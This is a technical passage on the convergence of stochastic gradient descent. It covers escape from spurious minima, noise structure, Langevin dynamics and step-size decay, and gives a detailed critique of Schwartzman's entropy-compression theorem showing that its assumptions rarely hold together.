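The energy is zero from every starting point if and only if there are no spurious minima. The time to find a global minimum then grows more slowly than exponentially in 1/η. This does not determine how the time grows with the size of the model, and that growth is the difficulty with parity in the networks that Furman and colleagues studied.

Spurious minima add little to the time if their depth is well below ησ². Under an additional lower bound on the noise, Azizian and colleagues show that E is at most about 2/σ² times the largest climb SGD has to make on its best route, plus a correction that vanishes when the noise is close to Gaussian. With η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, a spurious minimum 0.001 deep multiplies the time by only e^0.2, or about 1.2.

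Azizian and colleagues cite earlier work showing that hidden layers of about √N neurons, where N is the number of training examples, can make a neural network's spurious minima arbitrarily shallow. Ruling out spurious minima entirely had required a layer of N neurons. But two adjacent layers of √N neurons already have N weights between them, so the result doesn't clearly apply to networks that are underparameterised by parameter count.

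### Noise that fades inside a spurious valley

The simple formula assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. In the three-example picture, the barrier between the spurious minimum at (2, 2) and the saddle is 0.21 high. The noise variance at the saddle, along the line joining the two points, is about 0.14. With η = 0.5, the formula predicts an escape after a few hundred steps.

At the spurious minimum, however, the variance is about 0.0000008. All three gradients are almost zero there, because the model fits example 3 perfectly and the loss on examples 1 and 2 is nearly flat. A step on example 1 or 2 moves each coordinate by only 0.0007. Just getting from (2, 2) to (1.8, 1.8) takes about 160 steps in a row on examples 1 and 2, since one step on example 3 brings each coordinate back to within 0.02 of 2. The chance of drawing only those two examples that many times is about 10⁻²⁸.

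In practice the noise often shrinks as the loss falls. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) derives a noise term proportional to the training loss. If the variance at loss L is σ²(L), the effective barrier for a climb becomes 2∫dL/σ²(L). When the variance equals L, this is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the loss at the pass to the loss at the minimum. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes an analysis of SGD in which the escape rate also depends on a barrier in the logarithm of the loss.

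A barrier of the same height then takes longer to cross at a lower loss. With η = 0.01, climbing from a loss of 1.0 to 1.1 takes about 1.1²⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁸ steps, while climbing from 0.1 to 0.2 takes about 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰ steps. This helps SGD stay in good valleys, but makes it harder to leave a spurious valley with low loss.

When the noise depends on the parameters, the region SGD visits most in the long run may not be the global minimum, according to an earlier result by the same group that Malick includes in his slides. SGD still reaches the global minimum at some point, but it may then leave without anyone noticing, because the minimum loss L* is usually unknown.

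### Noise that misses some directions

The theorem also requires noise in every direction, which batches may not produce. Batch noise is a combination of the differences between the n examples' gradients and their average. These differences sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions. The noise can therefore reach every direction only if the model has fewer parameters than examples, so being underparameterised helps.

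An example here means whatever SGD samples as a unit. If SGD samples whole sequences, a language model can have fewer parameters than training tokens and still have too few examples for the noise to cover every direction in parameter space. The K2-Horizon flagship has about 200 parameters per training sequence, so plain SGD would give it noise in at most about 0.5% of the directions at any point.

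Even with enough examples, the condition that gradient noise acts in every direction fails at some points of every ordinary network with two or more interchangeable hidden neurons. If two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every batch changes both in the same way, so the noise cannot separate them. No batch changes the weights of a dead ReLU neuron. Azizian and colleagues give smooth neural networks trained on random batches as an example that meets their assumptions, but random batches alone do not produce noise in every direction.

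Training from random initial weights almost never starts with two identical neurons, but gradient noise can pull the weights towards such a point. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) studies this attraction towards parameter settings equivalent to a smaller network, where a neuron no longer contributes or several neurons have become copies of each other. In its experiments, larger learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons. Adding noise, the usual remedy for slow escape, can therefore reduce a network's effective size.

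### Barriers in real networks

Predicting an escape time requires knowing the height of the lowest pass out of a valley. Any path between two solutions gives an upper limit on the barrier between them, but nobody knows where the global minimum of a large underparameterised network is, or how deep the other valleys on the way are. Small errors matter because the escape time grows exponentially with the barrier height. At η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, mistaking a barrier of 0.15 for one of 0.1 makes the estimate about 22,000 times too short.

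Knowing the barrier's height may not be enough to predict the escape time. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured escape times in deep linear networks with 170 parameters. The times followed the exponential law, but with an effective barrier about 50 times the actual difference in loss. The paper attributes this to a saddle much flatter than the minimum in the directions across the path. This explanation is doubtful because a flatter saddle makes escape faster in the Eyring–Kramers formula. The way SGD's noise varies with the parameters may explain the result better.

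### Adding Gaussian noise

One can guarantee noise in every direction by adding it. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, study the update

W ← W − ηg + √(2η/β) ζ,

where g is the batch gradient, ζ is a standard Gaussian vector, and β is the inverse temperature. They assume that every example's loss is non-negative and smooth, and that far from the origin its gradient points outwards strongly enough to keep the run in a bounded region. Weight decay can ensure this too. The surface inside that region may have any number of stationary points.

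The argument has three steps.

1. With a small enough step size, the update stays close to a diffusion with the same temperature.
2. In the long run, the diffusion's distribution becomes proportional to exp(−βL). The rate at which it gets there depends on a number λ, the spectral gap.
3. A random draw from that distribution has an average excess training loss of at most about D/(2β), up to a logarithmic factor, where D is the number of parameters.

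This result gives an explicit number of steps, unlike the theorem of Azizian and colleagues, but the number is proportional to 1/λ. In general, Raginsky and colleagues can only bound 1/λ by an exponential in β + D. They call this estimate very conservative and suggest that the structure of a particular problem might remove the dependence on D. The dependence on β is unavoidable when there are several minima, because the diffusion has to cross the barriers between them, which takes a time of order exp(βΔ).

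The large β needed for a low loss makes crossing barriers slow. For an excess loss of ε, the third step needs β to be about D/(2ε), so crossing a barrier of height Δ takes a time of about exp(DΔ/(2ε)). With 1,000 parameters, a barrier of 0.1 and a target of 0.01, this is e⁵⁰⁰⁰. The later *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) reduces the number of gradient evaluations needed, but for the mini-batch version this number is still proportional to 1/λ⁵.

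Plain SGD with uniform noise and a fixed step size has the same problem, with 2/(ησ²) in place of β. Near a minimum, every direction adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss, so a model with more parameters needs a smaller step size to reach the same accuracy, which slows escape. The step size and the noise variance cancel, leaving the same exponent, DΔ/(2ε). *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026) also finds that the best choice of fixed noise gives a time exponential in the product of the dimension and the barrier height.

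Raginsky and colleagues treat batch noise as an error to suppress in their guarantee. They recommend a batch size of at least 1/η, where the step size η must be at most (ε/log(1/ε))⁴ and ε now stands for the accuracy parameter of their theorem. For ε = 0.1, the step size must be below 0.000004 and the recommended batch size is at least about 280,000 examples.

Tsipory and colleagues also add Gaussian noise, but they avoid the exponential time only because their networks are wide enough to keep the tangent kernel away from zero.

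### Shrinking the step size

A fixed step size must be large enough to escape local minima and small enough to be accurate, whereas a decreasing step size can be large at first and small later. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a certain class of functions, SGD with Gaussian noise and a slowly decreasing step size comes, with probability at least 2/3, within ε of the lowest loss in a number of steps polynomial in D and 1/ε. It also proves that on some functions in the class, SGD with any fixed step size of order ε/D needs a number of steps exponential in D.

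The class consists of functions that, after a suitable rotation of the coordinates, are sums of terms that each depend on only a few coordinates. One example is

Σ [(xᵢ² − 1)² + 0.3xᵢ].

With 400 coordinates, this function has 2⁴⁰⁰ local minima, only one of which is global. But each coordinate has just two valleys, and the barrier between them does not get higher as D grows. While the step size is large, each coordinate can cross its barrier independently of the others. As the step size falls, the coordinates settle into their deeper valleys. The algorithm does not need the rotation or the terms as input.

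The proof also assumes that SGD at each fixed step size becomes independent of its starting point about as fast as the corresponding diffusion does. In experiments on this function with 400 coordinates, runs started near the spurious minimum needed a median of about 8 million updates to find a global minimum, which took 42 seconds. With a fixed step size, the time grew roughly exponentially with dimension. A version with interacting neighbouring coordinates, which the theorem does not cover, gave a similar contrast.

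Ozgul and colleagues note that no schedule can work in polynomial time for all non-convex functions, because global optimisation is NP-hard. They leave open whether their result extends to functions with weak interactions between coordinates. Interactions in neural networks can be strong, for example between the anti-aligned neurons of student networks and the neurons that compensate for them.

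## From progress on batches to progress on the dataset: theorem and proof

In a 2021 paper, revised in 2022, Schwartzman proves that if gradient steps raise accuracy on the batches they use and the model computes a simple function, then the model reaches high accuracy on the whole training set. The theorem doesn't depend on assumptions about barriers, valleys or the distance to a minimum, whereas estimates of escape times depend on barrier heights that nobody can measure in a large model. The model need not be a neural network. Schwartzman describes the result as the first convergence guarantee for general underparameterised models, with model size measured in bits.

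The target is a fixed classification accuracy of 1 − ε, whether or not that is the best the model can do.

### The five assumptions

Let acc(W, S) be the share of examples in a set S that the model with parameters W classifies correctly. Let X be the training set of n examples. Step j of an epoch trains on a batch B_j of b examples and changes the parameters from W_j to W_{j+1}. SGD stops when acc(W, X) reaches 1 − ε. The assumptions for a run of t epochs are as follows.

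1. Local progress: averaged over the steps of an epoch, a step raises accuracy on its own batch by more than β. As a formula, (b/n) Σ [acc(W_{j+1}, B_j) − acc(W_j, B_j)] > β, where β = β′ε for some constant β′.
2. Simplicity: at every step, K(acc(W_j, ·) | X) ≤ nβ³/512.
3. Large batches: b ≥ 8β⁻² ln²(tn³).
4. Smoothness: every example's loss is differentiable and smooth with constant C, even at the finite precision of the computer, and the step size α is below 1/C.
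5. Polynomial size: K(X) and the size of the model are at most polynomial in n.

K(x | y) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x when the program receives y as input and the length of y doesn't count. In the simplicity assumption, x is the accuracy function, which is 1 for every example the model gets right and 0 for every example it gets wrong. Since the program already has the dataset, it can specify this function with one bit per example, so the complexity is never much more than n bits for n examples. The assumption requires it to be far less, at most one bit for every 512,000 examples when β = 0.1.

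A model whose entire description fits within nβ³/512 bits meets the simplicity assumption, because the program can contain the model. A larger model can also meet the assumption if it computes a simple function.

If all this holds, SGD reaches accuracy 1 − ε within

O(K(X)/(γnβ³)) epochs

with high probability. Here γ is the share of epochs in which local progress and simplicity hold, and the other three assumptions must hold throughout. Nothing in the theorem shows that a real run can meet all five at once, and there are strong reasons to doubt it.

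### Procedures that compress their own random bits

The proof uses entropy compression, a technique for showing that a randomised procedure must stop. Sason (2026), in *The Lovász Local Lemma*, credits the idea to Robin Moser and the name to Terence Tao. Moser used it in 2009 to prove a case of the Lovász local lemma, which gives conditions under which one can avoid many unlikely events at once. Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, extended his result to almost all known applications of the lemma.

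*Moser's entropy compression argument* (Tao) and *A Kolmogorov Complexity Proof of the Lovász Local Lemma* (Computational Complexity, 2009) both explain the technique with a logic problem. The task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Suppose there are 1,000 clauses. Each joins 10 variables, some of them negated, with "or", and shares variables with at most 16 clauses, counting itself.

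The procedure starts from a random assignment. When a clause fails, the procedure gives that clause's 10 variables new random values. This may break neighbouring clauses, so the procedure repairs those before moving on. It is not obvious that these repairs ever end.

To prove that the repairs end, we run the procedure backwards. A clause of 10 variables fails for only one of its 1,024 possible settings, so if we know that a clause failed, we know the values of all 10 variables at that moment. If we have the final assignment and an ordered list of the repaired clauses, the current values of the last clause's variables are the random bits that the last repair used, and the values before that repair were the failing ones. Undoing the repairs one by one recovers every random bit, including the initial assignment.

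The list of repaired clauses is short. Marking the clauses at which a chain of repairs began takes 1,000 bits. Each remaining repaired clause is one of 16 neighbours of an earlier one, so 4 bits identify it, and another 2 bits mark where its repair begins and ends. Each repair therefore adds only 6 bits to the list, while using 10 random bits.

After 260 repairs, the procedure has used 2,600 random bits on top of the initial assignment. The final assignment is as long as the initial one, and the list has at most 2,560 bits, so together they describe all the random bits using at least 40 fewer bits. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ−c) programs shorter than ℓ − c bits, so fewer than one in 2^c strings of length ℓ can be described in more than c fewer bits. For c = 40 the chance is less than one in a trillion, so the procedure almost certainly stops within about 260 repairs.

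Sason gives a general version. Suppose each step makes one of q equally likely random choices, and the record and the current state together determine all the choices so far. If this pair can take at most A·aᵗ different values after t steps, with a < q, then the probability of reaching step t is at most A(a/q)ᵗ.

In Schwartzman's proof, the random bits encode the shuffle at the start of each epoch. There are n! orders of n examples, so a shuffle takes log₂ n! bits, which is about n log₂(n/e). For a billion examples this is 28.5 billion bits. The table shows how the two arguments correspond.

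| | Repairing clauses | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits used | 10 per repair | log₂ n! per epoch |
| State at the end | the final assignment | the trained parameters |
| Cost of describing those bits | 6 per repair | log₂ n! minus a saving |
| One-off cost | 1,000 bits for the starting clauses | K(X) bits for the dataset |

If every epoch allows a saving, the run cannot last long enough for the savings to exceed the one-off cost.

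### Running a gradient step backwards

To recover the shuffles, the decoding program has to undo SGD's steps as the clause argument undoes repairs. Suppose two parameter settings W and V both lead to the same point after a step on the same batch. Then

W − V = α(∇L_B(W) − ∇L_B(V)).

By smoothness, the right side has length at most αC‖W − V‖. Since αC < 1, the two sides can be equal only if W = V. So for a given batch, two different parameter values can't lead to the same result.

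The program finds the predecessor by brute force. It applies the gradient step to each parameter setting the computer can represent until one gives the right result. This would take impractically long, but Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the program, which is O(log n) bits.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues use the same argument for gradient descent on the full loss in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016). They also show that every point has a predecessor, and deduce from this that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle.

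Rounding can make a gradient step impossible to invert, which is why the smoothness assumption mentions finite precision. For example, with the loss w²/2, for which C = 1, and a step size of 0.5, every step halves w. In exact arithmetic, doubling the new value recovers the old one. But if the computer stores w to one decimal place, the step maps the 21 values from −1.0 to 1.0 to the 11 values from −0.5 to 0.5, so some of them must end up at the same value.

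Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) met this problem in practice in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, when they ran SGD with momentum backwards to find out how the final error depends on settings such as the step size. Momentum keeps a running average of gradients and multiplies it at each step by a factor below 1, which discards its lowest bits. The reversed run ended far from the true starting point until they stored the lost information, about 0.029 bits per parameter per step for a factor of 0.98. In Schwartzman's proof, storing these bits would lengthen the description and use up some of the saving.

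### Where the gains on batches go

Local progress cannot translate directly into accuracy on the whole dataset. For example, if n = 10⁹ and β = 0.1, then even for a single epoch tn³ is 10²⁷, whose natural logarithm is 62.2, so a batch must have at least 800 × 62.2², or about 3.1 million, examples. With batches of that size, an epoch has about 320 steps. The gains on the batches average more than 0.1, so they add up to more than 32, but accuracy only ranges from 0 to 1.

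The next batch is a random sample of the data that the model has not yet seen in this epoch, and SGD set the current parameters before using that batch. With batches this large, the model's accuracy on the new batch before the step is almost the same as its accuracy on all the unseen data. If the gains on each batch carried over to the unseen data, accuracy there would pass 100% after ten steps. Over the whole epoch, it can rise by at most 100 percentage points, or about 0.3 points per step on average.

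So most of each gain must be specific to its batch, or at least to data the model has already seen. Either the model stays better on the examples it has already seen in this epoch than on the rest, or it loses most of its gain on each batch during later steps. In both cases the model's accuracy carries information about the order in which SGD used the data, and the proof uses this information to shorten the description of the shuffle.

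### Two toy cases

The simplest case of the model remembering what it has seen is when it is right on every example from the first half of the epoch and wrong on the rest. Its accuracy function then reveals which half each example was in. With 8 examples there are 40,320 possible orders, which take 15.3 bits to distinguish. Knowing which four came first leaves 4! × 4! = 576 orders, which take 9.2 bits. For large n the saving is almost one bit per example.

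The opposite extreme is a model that forgets. Suppose that each step makes the model right on its entire batch, but that the model is right on only half of all the examples used so far. The program can then work backwards from the parameters at the end of the epoch. For example, if the model has been trained on 1,000 examples and the last batch had 10, there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible last batches. But all 10 examples must be among the 500 that the model gets right, which leaves 2.5 × 10²⁰ possibilities and saves 10 bits, again one per example. Once the program has recovered the last batch, it can undo the last step and repeat the procedure for the previous batch.

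Real differences in accuracy are less extreme, but a similar count applies. If the model gets a share p of N examples right and we draw m of them at random without replacement, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the sample's accuracy exceeds p by δ or more with probability at most exp(−2mδ²). The same bound holds for falling short of p by δ or more. Few samples are this unusual, so identifying one of them takes at least 2mδ² fewer bits than identifying an arbitrary sample, apart from O(log N) bits to record how many of its examples the model gets right. Schwartzman obtains the same saving by counting the ways to choose the right and the wrong examples separately.

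### When accuracy on seen and unseen data differs

The first case in the proof covers epochs in which, at some step, the model's accuracy on seen data differs from its accuracy on unseen data by at least β/4. The step must not be in the first or last β/8 of the epoch, so that both sets contain at least βn/8 examples.

The accuracy on the whole dataset lies between the accuracies on the two sets, so at least one set differs from the whole by β/8 or more. The program uses this set as its unusual sample. With m at least βn/8 and δ at least β/8, the saving is at least

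2 · (βn/8) · (β/8)² = nβ³/256 bits.

To use this, the program needs the accuracy function of the model at that step. The description has to include this function, because computing it by running SGD backwards would require the later batches, which the program doesn't yet have. This is the only place where the proof uses the simplicity assumption. Describing the function takes at most nβ³/512 bits, half of the saving, so at least nβ³/512 bits remain.

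In the case with a billion examples, the saving is 3,906 bits and describing the accuracy function takes at most 1,953, so the program saves at least 1,953 of the 28.5 billion bits in the shuffle, less a logarithmic term. The description can also use an approximation of the accuracy function, as long as its accuracy on the seen and unseen sets is within about β/100 of the model's.

### When the model forgets its batches

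In the remaining epochs, accuracies on seen and unseen data stay within β/4 of each other throughout the middle of the epoch. The model must then do better on the batch it has just trained on than on the rest of the seen data. To show this, the proof adds up the batch gains and subtracts everything else that could explain them.

| Stage of the argument | Sum over the epoch | Example |
|---|---|---|
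| Total gain on the batches | βn/b | 32.3 |
| After leaving out the first and last β/8 of the steps, where each gain is at most 1 | 3βn/(4b) | 24.3 |
| After allowing each new batch to start up to β/4 below the unseen data | βn/(2b) | 16.2 |
| After allowing accuracy on unseen data to rise by at most 1 | βn/(2b) − 1 | 15.2 |
| After allowing seen and unseen data to differ by up to β/4 | βn/(4b) − 1 | 7.1 |

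The proof needs large batches to justify its allowance for new batches. A batch of b examples falls β/4 short of the unseen data with probability at most exp(−bβ²/8). If b ≥ 8β⁻² ln(tn³), this is at most 1/(tn³), so with high probability no batch in the run falls that far short. The assumption squares the logarithm, and the extra factor makes the saving on each batch much larger than the O(log n) bits of bookkeeping the batch needs. Without the square, the example would need batches of only about 50,000.

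The last row of the table is the sum, over the steps, of how much better the updated model does on its latest batch than on all the seen data. For large enough n it is at least βn/(5b), so the average excess per step is at least β/5, or 0.02 in the example. The saving on a batch depends on the square of its excess. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the excesses are equal, so it is at least (n/b)(β/5)². Each batch has b examples, so the total saving is at least

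2b · (n/b) · (β/5)² = 2nβ²/25 bits.

This is 800,000 bits in the example, much more than the 1,953 in the other case.

The program recovers the epoch in reverse, as in the toy case.

1. It starts with the dataset and the parameters at the end of the epoch. At this point all n examples count as seen.
2. It computes which of the seen examples the model gets right, and uses this together with the shortened description to identify the last batch and the order of the examples in it.
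3. It undoes the gradient step on that batch, which gives the parameters before the step.
4. It removes the batch from the seen set and goes back to the second step.

The description need not include an accuracy function here, because the program computes each model itself. Without the savings, describing the batches and their internal orders would take exactly log₂ n! bits in total, the same as describing an arbitrary shuffle.

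Schwartzman's own calculation is looser here. He allows b log₂ N bits for an ordered batch from N seen examples, which counts choices with repetition. Over the epoch this exceeds log₂ n! by about (b/2) log₂(2πn/b) bits, although he records the excess as O(log n). In the example the excess is about 17 million bits, which is more than the saving. The theorem still holds because, for fixed β, the excess grows much more slowly than n. Counting choices without repetition also removes the excess.

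### Counting the epochs

Every epoch falls into one of the two cases and so saves at least nβ³/512 bits, up to a logarithmic term. Starting from the final parameters, the program recovers the last shuffle, undoes the last epoch, and repeats these two steps for each earlier epoch until it reaches the initial parameters.

Let M be the number of bits that the parameters take up. The full description consists of the dataset, the final parameters and one shortened shuffle per epoch, so its length is at most

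K(X) + M + t(log₂ n! − nβ³/512 + O(log n)).

It reproduces t random shuffles and the random initial parameters, which together contain M + t log₂ n! random bits. With probability at least 1 − 1/n², no description of these bits is more than O(log n) bits shorter than they are. Comparing the two lengths gives

t(nβ³/512 − O(log n)) ≤ K(X) + O(log n),

so t is at most about 512K(X)/(nβ³).

M cancels because the initial parameters are random too. If they were fixed, M would stay in the bound. For a model that satisfies the simplicity assumption by its size alone, M is at most nβ³/512, so keeping it would add only about one epoch.

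K(X)/n is the average number of bits per training example after the best possible compression. If this is 1,000 bits and β = 0.1, the bound is about 512 million epochs. Allowing for this many epochs raises the required batch size from 3.1 million to 5.4 million. The batch size depends on t, which depends on the size of the dataset. The assumption of polynomial size limits the effect on the batch size by making t at most polynomial in n and 1/β, so ln t is only of order ln(n/β).

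The saving is proportional to β³, so halving the average gain β multiplies the bound by eight. Epochs without local progress or simplicity yield no saving because the description includes their shuffles in full, but the program still undoes their steps. If only a fraction γ of the epochs yields a saving, the bound grows by a factor of 1/γ.

### How the target accuracy enters

The proof bounds the number of epochs for which local progress and simplicity can both hold, whatever the accuracy. The theorem then follows from the stopping rule. SGD stops only when it reaches accuracy 1 − ε, so if the assumptions hold for as long as it runs, it must reach that accuracy within that number of epochs.

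Schwartzman links β to ε with a separate calculation. Suppose that accuracy on the whole dataset stays at 1 − ε or above for an entire epoch. The model then gets at most εn examples wrong. Early in the epoch, only a small share of the unseen examples can be wrong, so a new batch leaves little to gain. Late in the epoch, the errors could all be among the few unseen examples that remain, which allows larger gains. Averaging over the epoch gives

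β ≤ (4/3)ε(1 + ln(n/b)).

In the example with ε = 0.01, the right side is 0.09, so an average gain of 0.1 per batch is impossible in an epoch where accuracy never falls below 99%. Schwartzman writes β as β′ε because the assumed gain has to shrink roughly in proportion to the accepted error. For fixed β′, the bound on the number of epochs therefore grows as 1/ε³.

### Progress on batches in k-means

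Batch progress can also carry over to the dataset without a compression argument. Schwartzman (2023), in *Mini-batch k-means terminates within O(d/ε) iterations*, proves this for a clustering algorithm. The data are n points, each with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and the loss is the average squared distance from a point to the nearest of k centres. Each iteration draws a random batch and moves the centres to fit it. The algorithm stops when an iteration lowers the loss on its batch by less than ε, which here is an amount of loss rather than a share of errors.

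The simplest version of the proof assumes that the computer stores each coordinate with a fixed number of bits, q. There are then at most 2^(qkd) possible sets of centres. By Hoeffding's inequality, the loss on a batch of order kd³/ε² points, up to logarithms, is within ε/4 of the full loss for every one of these sets. An iteration that lowers the batch loss by at least ε therefore lowers the full loss by at least ε/2. The full loss is at most d, so the algorithm stops after at most about 2d/ε iterations. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 200 iterations, however large the dataset.

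With the usual rule for moving the centres, a batch of order (d/ε)² is enough, up to logarithms. A smaller batch is harder to analyse because the new centres depend on it, so their loss on the batch may be lower than their loss on the full dataset. Schwartzman compares them with the centres that the same update would have produced from the full dataset. Those centres do not depend on the batch, so it gives an unbiased estimate of their loss. If the centres move slowly enough, the two sets are close together and have nearly the same loss.

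## Whether the assumptions of the local-progress theorem can hold together

Schwartzman's theorem guarantees an accuracy of 1 − ε for any run that meets its five assumptions. The lemmas in its proof imply that, on large datasets, almost no run can meet them all, so the theorem is true but nearly vacuous there. As before, I consider a billion training examples, an average batch gain of β = 0.1, batches of 3.1 million and about 320 steps per epoch.

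### The accuracy target

The compression argument limits how long batch progress can last, whatever the accuracy, and the target 1 − ε enters only through the stopping rule.

Suppose the labels are coin flips and the model has 61 parameters of 32 bits each. By the counting bound for small models, probably no parameter setting gets more than about 50.1% of a billion such labels right. The compression argument still applies, so the batch gains must fade while the model's accuracy is still close to chance.

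The proof shows that, within the stated number of epochs, either accuracy reaches 1 − ε or one of the assumptions fails. For a model that computes simple functions throughout, the local-progress assumption fails. The proof doesn't establish which outcome to expect. Batch gains early in a run are no evidence that the run will reach its target, because they also occur in runs that later stall.

### The dataset costs nothing to describe

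The bound of 512K(X)/(nβ³) epochs contains K(X) because the description of the run includes the dataset. This is unnecessary, since the decoding program can receive the dataset as an input. SGD draws the shuffles and the starting parameters without looking at the data, so their random bits are just as hard to compress when the program has the dataset.

The clause-repair argument already works this way. The list of clauses does not count towards the length of the encoding, because the decoder already has it. The 1,000 bits in that argument record where chains of repairs began, and those starting points depend on the random bits, whereas the dataset does not.

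Removing K(X) from the count leaves

t(nβ³/512 − O(log n)) ≤ O(log n).

In the example, an epoch saves at least 1,953 bits before bookkeeping. If each of the two logarithmic terms is 300 bits, then t ≤ 300/1,653, or about 0.18. Since t is a whole number, not even one epoch can satisfy all the assumptions, except with probability about 1/n². The uncorrected bound, with K(X) in the count and 1,000 bits per example, was 512 million epochs.

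### Why a reversible step cannot learn

The reason is the lemma that lets the proof run SGD backwards. By this lemma, a gradient step on a given batch never takes two different parameter settings to the same one. A computer can represent only finitely many settings, and a one-to-one map from a finite set to itself must reach every element. Each gradient step therefore only rearranges the possible settings.

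Suppose a model has one parameter with four possible values, two of which classify a certain batch correctly. A one-to-one step on that batch permutes the four values, so exactly two starting values end at a correct one. If the starting value is uniformly random, the chance of being correct is one half both before and after the step.

The same holds for any model. Schwartzman treats the initial parameters as fully random bits, so they are uniform over all settings. They stay uniform after any number of one-to-one steps, whatever the dataset and the order of the batches, so the parameters after a step are independent of the batch that SGD has just used. Accuracy on that batch therefore has the same distribution before and after the step, and the expected gain is exactly zero.

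This argument needs no assumption about simplicity or batch size. It still holds when the theorem requires progress in only a fraction γ of the epochs, because every epoch starts from uniform parameters and the count applies to each one separately.

At any given step, such a run is no more likely to have reached the target than a random draw of the parameters. This is much stronger than the volume hypothesis, which *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) tests. That hypothesis holds that, apart from the loss, the volume of each region of parameter space is the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces. When the steps are one-to-one on a finite set, even the loss has no influence.

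In exact arithmetic, a model can learn through reversible steps. The step w ← w/2 is one-to-one on the real numbers, yet it halves the length of the interval from −1 to 1. Two recent results show how far this reversibility extends. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (2025) covers fully connected, convolutional and attention networks, and proves that for almost all step sizes, the starting points that land in a set of zero volume also have zero volume. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that a gradient descent step turns a continuous distribution of parameters into another continuous one. Both results allow the distribution to become more and more concentrated. But a real number holds infinitely many bits, so in exact arithmetic the number M of parameter bits that the proof counts is not finite.

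### Starting from a non-uniform distribution

In practice, initial weights are not uniform over everything the computer can store. If the starting distribution has an entropy of H bits and the parameters take up M bits, the count becomes

t · (saving per epoch) ≤ M − H + O(log n).

A reversible run never erases information, so anything the parameters store about one epoch's shuffle stays in them permanently. The free space at the start is M − H, and progress ends when it is full.

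A standard normal value stored as a 32-bit floating-point number has an entropy of about 26.5 bits, which leaves 5.5 of the 32 bits free. For 61 parameters that is about 340 bits, less than a fifth of what one epoch requires. Starting from fixed weights frees all 1,952 bits, which is only about enough for one epoch.

Larger models that happen to compute simple functions have more free space, about 5.5 million bits with a million parameters. The proof saves 800,000 bits in each epoch where the model forgets its batches, so local progress could last at most seven epochs.

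### What a repair must account for

One-to-one steps conflict with optimisation even more directly. A one-to-one step for a fixed batch rearranges a finite set, so repeating it eventually returns the parameters to where they started. But by the descent lemma, with a step size below 1/C, every step with a non-zero gradient lowers the loss on that batch, so the parameters cannot return once they have moved. If the lemma also holds for the computed steps, they cannot move the parameters at all.

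Real training avoids the contradiction because rounding merges nearby parameter settings. Maclaurin and colleagues wrote that "optimization necessarily discards information". An ideal optimiser would send every starting point to the same optimum, so the starting point could not be recovered from the result.

A repaired proof would have to store the discarded bits. If an epoch discards λ bits and the shuffle allows a saving of s bits, the count becomes

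t(s − λ) ≤ M − H + O(log n).

This bounds t only when λ is smaller than s. A run can therefore make batch progress indefinitely only if it discards, on average, at least as much information as each epoch saves.

The discarded bits come from contraction. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, a step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αh, and storing the result on the same grid discards about log₂(1/(1 − αh)) bits. For αh = 0.02 this is 0.029 bits, the same as for a momentum factor of 0.98. If every parameter loses that much at each of 320 steps, an epoch discards about 9 bits per parameter. Above roughly 85,000 parameters, the total exceeds even the larger saving of 800,000 bits, so the count no longer imposes a limit.

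These figures assume equal contraction in every direction, which is unrealistic because some directions expand at a saddle and flat directions don't contract. A theorem would need an upper bound on the total contraction along the run. That bound would be a claim about the loss surface, and the theorem was meant to avoid such claims. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, give a general framework for defining and measuring the irreversibility of training. This framework might supply a definition of λ, but a bound on λ would still be needed.

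### How small the models are

Schwartzman says that underparameterised models satisfy the simplicity assumption trivially, but this is true only for models far smaller than "underparameterised" usually suggests. The limit is nβ³/512 bits. The table shows what this allows for β = 0.1, and its last column gives the smallest batch the theorem permits for a single epoch.

| Training examples | Complexity limit | Equivalent in 32-bit parameters | Smallest batch |
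|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 bits | none | 840,000 |
| 1 million | 2 bits | none | 1.4 million |
| 1 billion | 1,953 bits | 61 | 3.1 million |
| 15.1 trillion (pretraining tokens of the K2-Horizon flagship) | 29 million bits | 920,000 | 6.6 million |

In the first two rows, the batch would have to be larger than the dataset. In the last row, the released weights of the K2-Horizon flagship take up about 200,000 times as many bits as the limit allows. A model with a million 32-bit parameters would need about 16 trillion examples. Halving β divides the limit by eight.

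A large model can still meet the assumption, because only the list of examples it gets right has to be simple. At 100% accuracy this list is trivial to describe. But to stay under the limit just by listing its errors, a model could make only about 80 mistakes on a billion examples, which would leave it almost nothing to gain on any batch.

### When batch gains become dataset gains

At these sizes, local progress and simplicity contradict each other even without reversibility. Suppose a model's accuracy on one batch differs from its accuracy on the whole dataset by δ. A description of the shuffle could include the model's accuracy function, which takes at most 1,953 bits, and use it to describe the batch in 2bδ² fewer bits. For a random shuffle, the net saving cannot exceed a small bookkeeping term. Even if we allow a generous 1,000 bits for this term, δ is at most about 0.022 for b = 3.1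 million.

This limit applies to the model both before and after a step. If a step raises accuracy on its batch by 0.1, it must raise accuracy on the whole dataset by at least 0.056. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so an average gain above 0.1 can last for fewer than 18 steps, but the theorem requires it to last for at least one epoch (320 steps).

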